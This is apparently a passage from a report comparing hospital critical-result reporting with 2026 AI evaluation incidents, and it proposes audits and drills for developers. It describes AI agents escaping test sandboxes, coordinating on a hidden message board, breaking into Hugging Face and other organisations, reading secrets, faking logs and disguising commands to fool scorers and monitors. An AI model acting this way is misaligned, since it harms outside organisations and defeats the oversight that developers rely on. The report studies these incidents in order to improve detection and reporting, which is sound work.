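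Three days later, the joint statement added that the companies had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They did not announce a pause in research.

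The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Keeping the methods secret protects everyone who still uses the old cryptography, but without the dates, nobody outside can check how promptly the companies reported. They may fear that a timeline would help others work out the methods. They could still let an independent person see the dates and confirm how many days passed before the government heard.

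Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The difference makes sense because publication helps researchers improve a scheme that nobody relies on yet, but could help criminals attack one that protects people's bank accounts.

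### Goldwasser's objection to slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when people need time to fix a deployed system. But she objects to slowing the research, because people trust cryptographic systems that have survived many attempts to break them, and because she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies.

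The December findings support her last point. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third probably could too. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and might gain from more interest in the subject, but this doesn't weaken her argument.

One argument for a pause of a few months is that it might give operators time to replace vulnerable systems before anybody writes down a complete attack. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work. A pause at an American company would reduce what a thief could take from it, though it couldn't stop a foreign laboratory from making its own discovery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when", The Jerusalem Post reported.

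The NSA was also considering more lasting controls, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports experts' objection that a clearance rule could shut foreign staff out of research they had started.

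Giving the NSA a first look creates a more basic problem, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complained that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." An agency that wants to use a flaw has a reason to delay the fix. Under the clearing-house proposal, the coordinator would send each report to several defenders, so at least one agency without that conflict could press for a fix.

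Developers will also notice what happens to those who report. Wheatley mentions a source who described Anthropic's researchers as extremely frustrated by the pause. If telling the government early means losing months of work, a company may decide next time that its evidence isn't quite strong enough to report. A government that wants early notice should keep the duty to report separate from any decision to halt research, and give the developer reasons and an end date for any halt it requests.

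### Leaks and false alarms

A finding becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking it within a month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 people and about 40% with 50. The 1% is invented, but the growing risk seems a good reason to tell only a few people with authority to act, and to leave dangerous details out of the first notice, as the contractor did in the message to the duty officer.

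But secrecy doesn't prevent false alarms. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, though Faisal says it had not. After the December 2 warning, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value that week, according to Wheatley.

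The private reports to the government probably did little to cause this. People learned from the public warning that they should act faster, but not which systems were weak, so they had to guess. The warning did at least include a clear request to move to the new standards, which was good advice whatever the weakness was. Without that request, it would have caused the same alarm and done less good.

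False reports to a government do less harm, but they add up. In the earlier example of automated screening, two stages left about 14 false alerts and 5 real cases. If five developers each had these results and forwarded them all, officials would receive about 70 false reports and 25 real ones. A developer should therefore have a person read the transcripts before it sends a capability finding to a government. If an attack appears to be in progress, the developer should call the targeted organisation without waiting for that review, because the organisation would much rather receive a mistaken call than none.

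So the right order of calls depends on who can reduce the harm:

| Finding | First outside call | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A model has entered someone else's system | The system's owner, once someone has stopped the run | The authorities, then developers whose models may behave in the same way |
| An unreleased model can help a novice with a biological weapon | A named government contact, once a second person has checked the transcripts | Other developers, without the protocol |
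| A model has found a weakness in widely used cryptography | A named government contact and the people who can replace the weak system | The public, with advice on what to change |

In Heron's case, the engineer and the second reader finish on Saturday at 21:00, with 8 successes in 40 runs. The head of safety phones the government contact that evening, although no law requires it. She describes the kind of help the model gave, the number of successes, the block on access and the remaining doubts. She keeps the transcripts in the restricted folder and promises an update by Monday at noon. If the engineer later discovers that the model copied its answers from a file in the test environment, the head of safety calls again to withdraw the notice and asks the contact to tell everyone who received it.

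## How reporting failed in hospitals and in the 2026 evaluation incidents

The Heron case goes fairly well once the contractor opens the log. The duty officer answers, understands the message and blocks the right model. Real warnings often fail at one of these steps. Investigators have traced enough lost hospital results to identify the main ways this happens, and the timelines of the summer 2026 test incidents are detailed enough to sort in the same way.

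### Five ways to lose a warning

| Failure | Hospital example | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises the result | In 1969 a glucose of 6 lay on a Los Angeles ward overnight | One patient, who died |
| Nobody reports it | A radiologist's call list was missing the page with a teacher's suspicious mammogram | One patient |
| It goes to the wrong person | Software in Houston alerted laboratory staff and left out the patient's own clinician | More than a third of positive bowel-cancer screens |
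| The recipient doesn't answer | A hospital called the admitting physician, who was often not the one on duty | No read-back from the right provider within five minutes in 49.5% of cases |
| The recipient doesn't act | Houston clinicians opened imaging alerts but didn't follow them up in time | About 6% of all alerts |

These figures have different denominators, so they can't be used to tell which failure is most common. They are still useful because each failure needs a different remedy. Faster phone calls won't help a patient whose name is on a page that nobody received, and a count of unopened alerts will miss the results that clinicians opened but did not act on.

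Some cases fit more than one row. The 1969 result belongs in the first row because Lundberg's remedy was to make the laboratory recognise the danger, though it could also count as a failure to act. Asking what would have shortened the delay also helps to choose a row for an AI incident.

### OpenAI's 54 days

According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, one of the company's teams first saw an agent using an improvised message board around May 26. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation were leaving each other notes there. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. The alert that finally led OpenAI to shut the evaluation down came on July 19, about 54 days later.

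Those 54 days contain several separate delays.

| Dates in 2026 | Length | What happened | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 to June 27 | 32 days | One team has seen the message board and the internet access, but the news doesn't reach the leaders who handle incidents | Not reported, or reported to the wrong person |
| June 27 to July 5 | 8 days | A security tool flags agents scanning the research network. On-call staff trace this to a cyber evaluation and advise that the run need not stop | Recipient doesn't act |
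| July 5 to July 7 | 2 days | After an outage, responders open a security incident, take a compromised server offline and block the weaknesses they know about. Cyber tests resume | Incomplete action |
| July 7 to July 11 | 4 days | Agents get back online and rebuild their message board | Not recognised |
| July 11 to July 19 | 8 days | Agents break into Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, then turn to OpenAI's own systems | Not recognised |

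More than half of the time passed before the first security alert, while someone at the company already knew that agents were breaking the rules. The team may have told a colleague or a manager. But on July 5, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

The June 27 responders had also noticed the message board, so at least two groups had come across it before the July incident. A hospital keeps a patient's results in one chart, so a doctor checking tonight's potassium can also see last month's. An AI developer could keep a similar record for each model and each evaluation, listing every odd behaviour observed, and whoever answers an alert would open it first. Without such a record, three groups can each see part of the problem and judge it tolerable.

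Unlike a late blood result, the delay in May and June may also have affected how a new model learned to behave. OpenAI was training new research models at the time, including the one that later drove the attack, while agents could still use the message board and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, as did attempts to probe the company's systems, which training rewarded. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in July. If so, an early call could have stopped one run and also let engineers fix the training before the model learned from it.

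### The decision not to stop and the decision to restart

On June 27, the on-call staff investigated the alert and found its source, which is much of what a hospital would want. They then advised against stopping the run, perhaps because network scanning is normal in a hacking test. They had explained the alert correctly, but that didn't establish that the agents were staying where they were supposed to be. The staff had also found that agents were using a shared server to move around the network.

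Stopping that run might have prevented the July 4 outage. That alone probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attacking agents came from runs that OpenAI launched after the tests resumed. The July 7 decision to restart therefore matters more than the June 27 advice, although people will find the advice more shocking.

By July 7 OpenAI had rebuilt the server, removed a shared password and told the software's maker about a flaw. These steps treated the incident as a security problem and did not change the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The first agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. A doctor who lowers a patient's potassium also tries to find out why it was high, because it may otherwise soon rise again. The equivalent would have been to ask, before restarting, why the agents had attacked the server and whether they would try something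 else.

The timing may have made reporting harder. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had too few people on duty. But evaluations keep running when staff go home, so a developer should expect many of its urgent findings to arrive outside working hours.

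### Five and a half hours on July 19

The security tool raised the alert after detecting unusual activity by accounts connected with the shared server. OpenAI's responders investigated, linked the activity to the cyber evaluation, and began stopping its runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

The agents kept working in the meantime. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take about 2,000 actions in that time, and more than one was running. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud store. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their container.

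This delay belongs in the last row of the hospital list, although somebody did act, but only after investigating. Nine days later, the UK's AI Security Institute detected a problem and stopped its own runs within about an hour. Its staff had a clearer sign, since they saw data leaving their systems, whereas OpenAI's alert concerned accounts inside the company. They had also had a week to read about OpenAI's experience. Still, OpenAI could have paused the evaluation while it investigated.

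Stopping the evaluation also didn't stop the model everywhere. By July 23, OpenAI reported that other workloads involving the same family of research models had been shut down, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the main model. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found another version from that family still running and shut it down too. A duty officer who orders a block should therefore ask for a list of every place where the model runs.

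### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion that week. The company closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were.

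Its investigators then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. They switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they said would usually take days. An organisation that might receive a call from an AI developer should have such a model ready.

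On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. For the next three days, each company had evidence that the other needed. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, and called again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. During that call, the two companies established good evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

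OpenAI's agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days later. Nobody at OpenAI withheld the news during that time, because nobody there had connected the attack to its agents. When an attack by unknown AI agents becomes public, a developer can routinely check whether the agents are its own. OpenAI had particular reason to check, because it had found its agents controlling one of its own servers twelve days before.

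### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic asked that question after OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing old test transcripts on Thursday, July 23. The same day they found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cyber evaluations. By Friday they had identified three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three had happened in an environment built by Irregular, the commercial evaluator. Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on Monday, July 27, and published an account on Thursday, July 30.

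The earliest of these incidents dated from April. That stopped being the earliest in August, when Anthropic discovered a fourth, from January.

| Interval | Length | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| January incident to its discovery in August | 6 to 8 months | Not recognised |
| April incident to its discovery on July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks | Not recognised |
| First suspicious transcripts to the end of testing, July 23 | Same day | None |
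| Discovery of three incidents to the first notices, July 24 to 27 | 3 days | Not reported |
| Attempts to reach the third organisation | Still going on July 30 | Recipient doesn't answer |

Anthropic's best decision was to stop every cyber test because of transcripts that only might have shown internet access. It confirmed the incidents the next day, while the tests were stopped. OpenAI's on-call staff had done the reverse in June.

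The three days before the notices included a weekend. They added only about 3% to the delay since April, so Anthropic would have saved far more time by reading its transcripts earlier. In the worst incident, Claude had taken login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic may have spent the weekend working out whom to call and checking what had happened, but a provisional call on Friday would have let the owners change their passwords before Monday. That mattered because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, and any criminal could have repeated the basic techniques Claude used.

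Anthropic couldn't reach the third organisation at first, but it had notified everyone by the time it published its later assessment. A hospital usually has its patient's telephone number, whereas a developer whose model has broken into a stranger's website may have only a contact form. The developer therefore needs to prepare other ways to reach the site's owner, such as through the company that hosts the site or a national cybersecurity agency.

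The January incident shows that a search can miss something even when people know what they are looking for. Anthropic wanted quick results for its July review, so it had an AI agent search the transcripts. The agent overlooked a set of tests that had also had internet access, and staff noticed them only while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse. It is better evidence than the first search, but like a low test score, it cannot rule out a problem, because Claude might have missed something.

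The incidents stayed hidden for so long partly because few people were looking. Anthropic admitted that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Three of the four incidents involved a single run each. If reviewers sampled a hypothetical 10% of runs at random, they would have a 90% chance of missing any one of these three.

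Reading every transcript might not have been enough either. Anthropic later ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors that watch a model live and can block it reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But some of the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Claude Mythos 5 uploading malicious software to a public site, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A laboratory judges whether a potassium result is serious without relying on the patient's opinion, and a monitor likewise needs evidence that the model can't influence, such as the network addresses that the test machine contacted.

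### Irregular, Meta and Moonshot

Irregular missed the incidents for different reasons. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces several customers' reports to one test scenario, in which the name of an invented company matched a real web address by chance. Models targeted the real site in only a handful of runs. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of attacks that the models were supposed to make, and ordinary security software flags most of those too.

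That makes recognition hard for anyone who has to judge each attack by its content. Checking where the traffic went is much easier, but only if everyone agrees where it may go. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access and had told Claude so, while Irregular sometimes allows controlled access to make a test realistic. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. An outside connection could therefore have been an emergency to one of them and routine to the other. The evaluation contract should specify whether to treat such a connection as an emergency.

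Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Only two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in an incident in the same environment, as OpenAI reported on August 4. OpenAI's July 21 public disclosure of its own failure had started this chain of notifications, which months of monitoring elsewhere had not done.

The next disclosure came from Meta on August 5. One of its models had hacked another company during a cyber test after a testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). This fits Irregular's scenario, though Irregular didn't name its customers. Two days after Meta's disclosure, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, identifying the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and asking how well Meta detects anomalies in real time and who there may authorise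 tests with reduced safeguards. Those are the right questions to ask about the first and last rows of the hospital list.

The security firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, when the model got online through a badly configured test environment and copied the answers from a public site (The Next Web, 2026). Nobody was hacked. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the argument that followed over whether to blame the model or the environment. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot could warn other testers about the behaviour but could not stop their copies, so each tester needs its own duty officer.

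### Judging the decisions without hindsight

Reading these timelines fairly means separating what people could see on each date from what they learned afterwards, because missed signs can seem obvious in hindsight.

| Date | What staff at OpenAI could see | What the company established later |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents had been leaving each other notes for two weeks |
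| June 27 | Agents scanning the network and passing messages through a shared server | Agents had gained administrator access to that server the day before |
| July 5 | An administrator-level break-in on the server | The message board mattered, and another team had seen it in May |
| July 17 | A report that unknown AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | The agents were OpenAI's |

People could have recognised the May sighting as important without hindsight, because an agent had reached the internet when it wasn't allowed to, and a developer can list that kind of behaviour in advance. The restart on July 7 also looks doubtful given what people knew then, because agents had just taken over a server and only the known weaknesses had been fixed.

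The advice of June 27 is harder to judge. Cyber tests routinely produce alarming traffic, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed. If there were hundreds, one mistake is weak evidence that they lacked skill. The advice is still open to criticism because a pause would have caused little disruption. The staff didn't have to predict an attack on another company to conclude that agents moving around the research network should be paused until Monday.

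OpenAI seems to have been unsure how strongly to criticize its own response. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter article published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because there was plenty to detect. From the evening of July 8 to the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, or roughly nine a minute, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but hadn't switched them on for these tests. But it improved the monitors' ability to spot this sort of behaviour while investigating this incident,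 so the estimate may overstate how well they work. A page also wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agents, since the security team had received an alert in June too.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope, so the account of when staff saw something and what they decided comes from OpenAI. At the company's request, advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike validated its key findings. OpenAI also had little to gain from inventing the May sighting, because it makes the company look worse.

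METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. They did this to fool the scoring program, but it could also fool a responder reading the same transcript at night. Developers should keep a second log where the agents can't reach it.

The companies' first explanations also changed. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable model in the attack as "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model. Anthropic revised its explanation more. In July it considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude had written that it thought the targets were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It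 regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Publishing early was still right, since it led other companies to look. But the diagnosis affects whom people alert. Those who think their test environment is faulty will call an engineer and may never tell the team that trains the model. An early notice should therefore describe what the model did and leave the cause open.

### What the companies changed

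Each company has announced changes, and most of them correspond to one of the five hospital failures.

| Failure | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Not recognised | OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Anthropic has a live classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment |
| Not reported | OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity |
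| Wrong person | OpenAI will specify which teams must take part in a response |
| No answer | OpenAI pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and is working on automatic shutdown if they don't respond. Hugging Face now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week |
| No action | OpenAI's responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

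OpenAI's severity triggers are meant to cover model behaviour and security signals that may indicate misalignment. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another organisation's security. An agent on an improvised message board would count as unauthorised coordination even if it had done no damage. The planned protocol also covers behaviour that an employee notices, so the sighting in May should have led to a call.

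The company is also clarifying who may make decisions such as pausing or ending a run, isolating a system, coordinating notices to affected organisations, and approving a restart. Naming someone to approve restarts could have made the most difference in July, provided that person had to hear from the alignment researchers as well as the security team.

If the alert on July 19 had paged someone immediately, the 30-minute rule would have paused the evaluation by 12:33 instead of 17:37. Even if the notification had taken another half hour, which is OpenAI's target, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, well before they read the 956 secrets. OpenAI announced the rule for alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning, but it should also apply to alerts from ordinary security tools, like the one that raised the July 19 alert.

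Anthropic relies more on automation for the first response. When its classifier flags an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human, so the response doesn't have to wait for an investigation. A false alarm ends a harmless test, but a developer can run it again. Anthropic has also expanded its monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and it signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with access to staff and transcripts.

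Irregular plans to get its customers' written agreement on each test's assumptions, review more runs by hand, and recheck invented names before every run. It also wants companies to have a framework for sharing transcripts in place before an incident. In the next chain of calls, a developer could then send the evidence along with the warning.

Under all of these plans, someone can still decide that an alert is harmless. OpenAI's responders may let a run continue if they establish that the alert is a "false positive". The staff on June 27 could have believed they had done this, since they knew which test was causing the scanning. Anthropic has had a similar problem with its training environments. Its automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening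 its criteria for dismissing a flag. For a cyber test, responders could be required to check the network log and find no contact with any system outside the test before letting the run continue, even if they know which evaluation set off the alert.

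## Checking that the protocol is followed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular have announced stricter rules since the summer. Their staff may not follow these rules at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, and a company's own impression is poor evidence of whether they do. For about twenty years, American hospitals have had to show inspectors records of whether staff follow the rules for reporting critical test results.

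### Inspections, logs and comparisons between laboratories

*Don't fail to communicate critical test results* (Spath, 2008) describes how the Joint Commission's surveyors read patients' records to see whether staff had followed the rules, and asked for the hospital's list of critical results, its target times and its method of measurement. Because the goal for reporting critical results had applied since 2005, surveyors also expected at least 12 months of data on timeliness, and evidence that the hospital had used the data to report results faster. Surveys were still finding problems three years after the goal took effect.

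A patient's record is a good place to start because it contains the result even if nobody phoned about it, so a surveyor can find missed calls. A surveyor who sees a haemoglobin below 6, one of Spath's examples, can check whether anybody phoned, who took the call, and how the patient was treated.

The log needs enough timestamps to show where delays occur. For a scan, Spath wanted hospitals to record when the scan finished, when the radiologist read it, and when the ordering physician heard the result. If hospitals recorded only the last two, the log would not show that a scan had waited six hours to be read.

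A hospital also can't tell from its own log whether its score is good. *Assessment monitoring of laboratory critical values* (Wagar, Stankovic and colleagues, 2007) followed 180 laboratories that submitted figures every quarter for 2 to 16 quarters between 2001 and 2004. All of them used the same definition of a successful notification, and the study measured how many critical values per 1,000 results had no documented notification. The longer a laboratory took part, the better its reporting became, for both inpatients (p = 0.01) and outpatients (p = 0.003).

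Laboratories had fewer undocumented results for inpatients if ward clerks weren't allowed to take the calls, or if staff had to call even about patients whose results were repeatedly critical. Documentation was also better at laboratories that the American blood banks' association had recently inspected.

This study had no comparison group, so reporting may have been improving everywhere. The laboratories that kept sending figures may have been the most motivated, and some may only have got better at recording calls they were already making. Wagar and colleagues suggest that the three factors may simply be signs of a well-run institution. But the programme is cheap, and AI developers could copy it by sending the same few figures each quarter to a neutral body that tells each developer where it ranks.

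### How the definition changes the score

The shared definition matters because small differences in wording can change a score substantially. In the College of American Pathologists' audit of 121 laboratories, 96% of calls included a read-back. Results that nobody reported by phone can't lower that percentage, because it counts only calls. If a laboratory has 100 critical results, reports 90 of them by phone and gets a read-back for 86, it can give its read-back rate as 96% of calls or 86% of results.

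According to CAP Today, the audit also didn't count a repeat result as critical if staff had already called about the same substance and the laboratory's written policy didn't require another call. An AI developer that tests many versions of a model will want a similar rule, and should publish how many findings the rule excludes.

Time limits have an even larger effect. *Critical insights* reports that a laboratory at a kidney hospital in Multan, Pakistan, passed on 99.82% of its critical results within 30 minutes. It compares this with 86.9% within 15 minutes at a Turkish university hospital's laboratory.

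| | Multan | Turkish hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 99.82% | 86.9% |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Clock starts | When staff verify the result | When the computer flags the result |
| Critical results | 6,152 in three and a half years | 2,018 in two months |
| Late calls | 11 | 265 |
| Score with a 30-minute limit | 99.82% | About 95% |

The last row comes from the Turkish laboratory's breakdown of its 265 late calls. About 37% of them, or roughly 99 calls, took more than 30 minutes. That is 5% of all its critical results, so the longer limit accounts for about 8 of the 13 percentage points between the two scores. The rest could be because Multan started its clock later, because the Turkish laboratory had many more critical results to handle (33 a day against 5), or because Multan did better work.

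Even the 99.82% is uncertain. *Critical insights* reports that 11 of 6,152 results were late, which produces that score, but it also reports that 6,130 were on time, which is 99.64%. That leaves 11 results counted as neither late nor on time. This may be a slip, but an auditor would ask whether those 11 had any recorded time.

An average can also hide where the delays are. The Turkish laboratory was late with 21% of its calls to ordinary wards and 5% of those to intensive care. Late calls clustered in the early morning, at lunch and around the end of the working day. About 16% of all calls went to ward secretaries, so for those patients the measured time ended before anyone who could treat them had been told.

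### Findings that nobody reported

A log of notifications contains only the findings that somebody reported. Suppose a developer has ten urgent findings in a year, and its staff recognise six and report each within an hour. The log will show that all six were reported on time, but it will omit the other four, which are in transcripts that nobody has read.

The incidents of 2026 would have produced logs like that. Anthropic had no reports about its April break-in until July 23, so none could have been marked late. KQED notes that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests, so an auditor who read OpenAI's list of outside notifications that week would have found nothing overdue.

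An audit therefore has to start from all the results and work forward. Multan's software makes this easy for a laboratory, since it flags every critical value and keeps the alert open until staff have dealt with it. An AI auditor has to build the equivalent:

1. List every run in the period from the system that launches them. A folder of saved results may be incomplete.
2. Apply a cheap mechanical check to every run, such as whether the model contacted an outside address.
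3. Have a careful reader examine the runs that the check flags.
4. Follow each real finding forward through the seven timestamps, from the end of the test to the notification of outsiders.

Anthropic's second search shows that this is possible for about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, the search covered many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. The mechanical stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude read only what that stage flagged.

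The second search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small test of the method. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unknown incidents would be.

Reading a random sample would not have replaced the mechanical check. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved a break-in, so a reader would have had to go through about 55,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Random samples are better for checking the screening itself, for instance whether the mechanical check misses a common kind of connection.

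Mission Local reports that agents in the OpenAI incident faked parts of their own activity logs, so the mechanical check should use network records that agents can't alter.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an audit covers 60 urgent findings from one year, and all were reported on time. If the true share of late reports is *p*, the chance of 60 on-time reports is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At *p* = 5% that chance is 4.6%, so with 95% confidence the true share is below about 5%. For *n* reports with none late, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

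| Cases, none of them late | Highest late rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Six punctual reports are therefore weak evidence that a developer reports on time. A developer that has six urgent findings a year and reports a third of them late would still have a clean record in about one year out of eleven. The Multan laboratory gets about 1,760 critical results in a full year, so it can measure its late rate within months. A developer with six a year would need a decade to collect 60, and by then it would have replaced its models and probably most of its protocol.

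Developers could reach 60 findings sooner by pooling their figures. If twelve developers had five findings each and none was late, the group's average rate of late findings would be below about 5%. But the average could still be that low if one careless developer had a higher rate.

### Planted findings and out-of-hours drills

A developer can add made-up cases to the real ones. Somebody outside the evaluation team writes a transcript in which a model connects to a forbidden address, and puts it among the real transcripts. If the monitor or the reader misses it, the developer learns of a failure in recognition that would not appear in any log of notifications. A drill can also start later in the chain, with a made-up orange finding that a tester must phone in at night. The security desk then blocks a dummy model kept for drills.

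Random timing matters because a 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours uncovered, and about three-quarters of randomly timed drills will fall in those hours. The Turkish figures are a reason to add some drills at shift changes.

People will tolerate only so many drill calls. If the developer made 60 at night each year and had six real findings, ten of every eleven calls would be drills, and the duty officer might stop hurrying. The developer could instead plant 48 transcripts, which take up only the first reader's time, and make 12 night calls. If every test succeeded, the developer could conclude that the reader's miss rate was below about 6%, but only that the rate of unanswered or late calls was below 22%. The two sets of tests shouldn't be counted together as 60 successes, because they check different steps.

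A few people need to know when drills are scheduled, so that they can end a drill before anyone phones a government or a supposed victim. The developer should report drill results separately from real cases.

Drills have two weaknesses that running more of them won't fix. First, they include only the kinds of finding that somebody thought of. Testing on past incidents helps a little, because nobody designed them. When Anthropic ran its tools on its three main incidents, the classifiers that block dangerous actions in some of its products would have stopped two. Second, the recipient has nothing to lose by acting on a drill. A duty officer who blocks a dummy model in four minutes may hesitate for days over a real one that colleagues plan to release on Monday, and only real cases can test for that.

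### Four measures

Four figures are enough for a quarterly report if their definitions leave little room for choice. The denominator for each is every urgent finding whose result became available that quarter, including any that an audit discovers later.

| Measure | Exact definition | Friday-night finding |
|---|---|---|
| Share recognised within the limit | A person identified the finding as urgent within one hour of the result becoming available, or of the first sign of an event in a log | Missed, at 3 hours |
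| Share with read-back | The responsible recipient repeated the model, the finding and the requested action, and the caller confirmed them | Met |
| Time to action, 95th percentile | The time within which 95% of findings led to a protective step that somebody had carried out and tested, or to written reasons for taking none. The clock starts as in the first measure, and open cases count at their current age | At most 4 hours |
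| Share with no owner | No named person with authority had accepted the finding 30 minutes after recognition, or a later handover left it without one | Had an owner |

If the developer had started its clock when the contractor opened the log, the Heron case would have passed on every measure. The three lost hours show up only because the definition starts the clock at 18:00.

With fewer than 20 findings, the 95th percentile is the longest time, so a developer with six findings should publish all six times. When an audit uncovers an old finding, the developer should revise the figures for the quarter it belongs to. For example, Anthropic discovered in August a break-in from January, which would have lowered its score for the first quarter.

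Staff can improve all four figures by marking fewer findings as urgent. A second reader should therefore regrade a random sample of the findings that staff marked yellow or dismissed as false alarms. On-call staff at OpenAI explained away the June 27 alert, so it would not have counted in these figures unless somebody reviewed it again.

### Who checks AI developers now

Several bodies can check part of this. They differ mostly in whether they can see inside the company.

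| Who checks | What they can see | How far they had got by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it has logged | Anthropic had searched its old transcripts twice |
| Outside investigators | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | METR had examined part of the OpenAI incident and signed an agreement with Anthropic |
| Raters of safety frameworks | Published documents | Scores for twelve developers |
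| California | Confidential reports, and internal records by subpoena | A lawsuit against OpenAI |
| New York | Incident reports, from January 2027 | Law not yet in effect |
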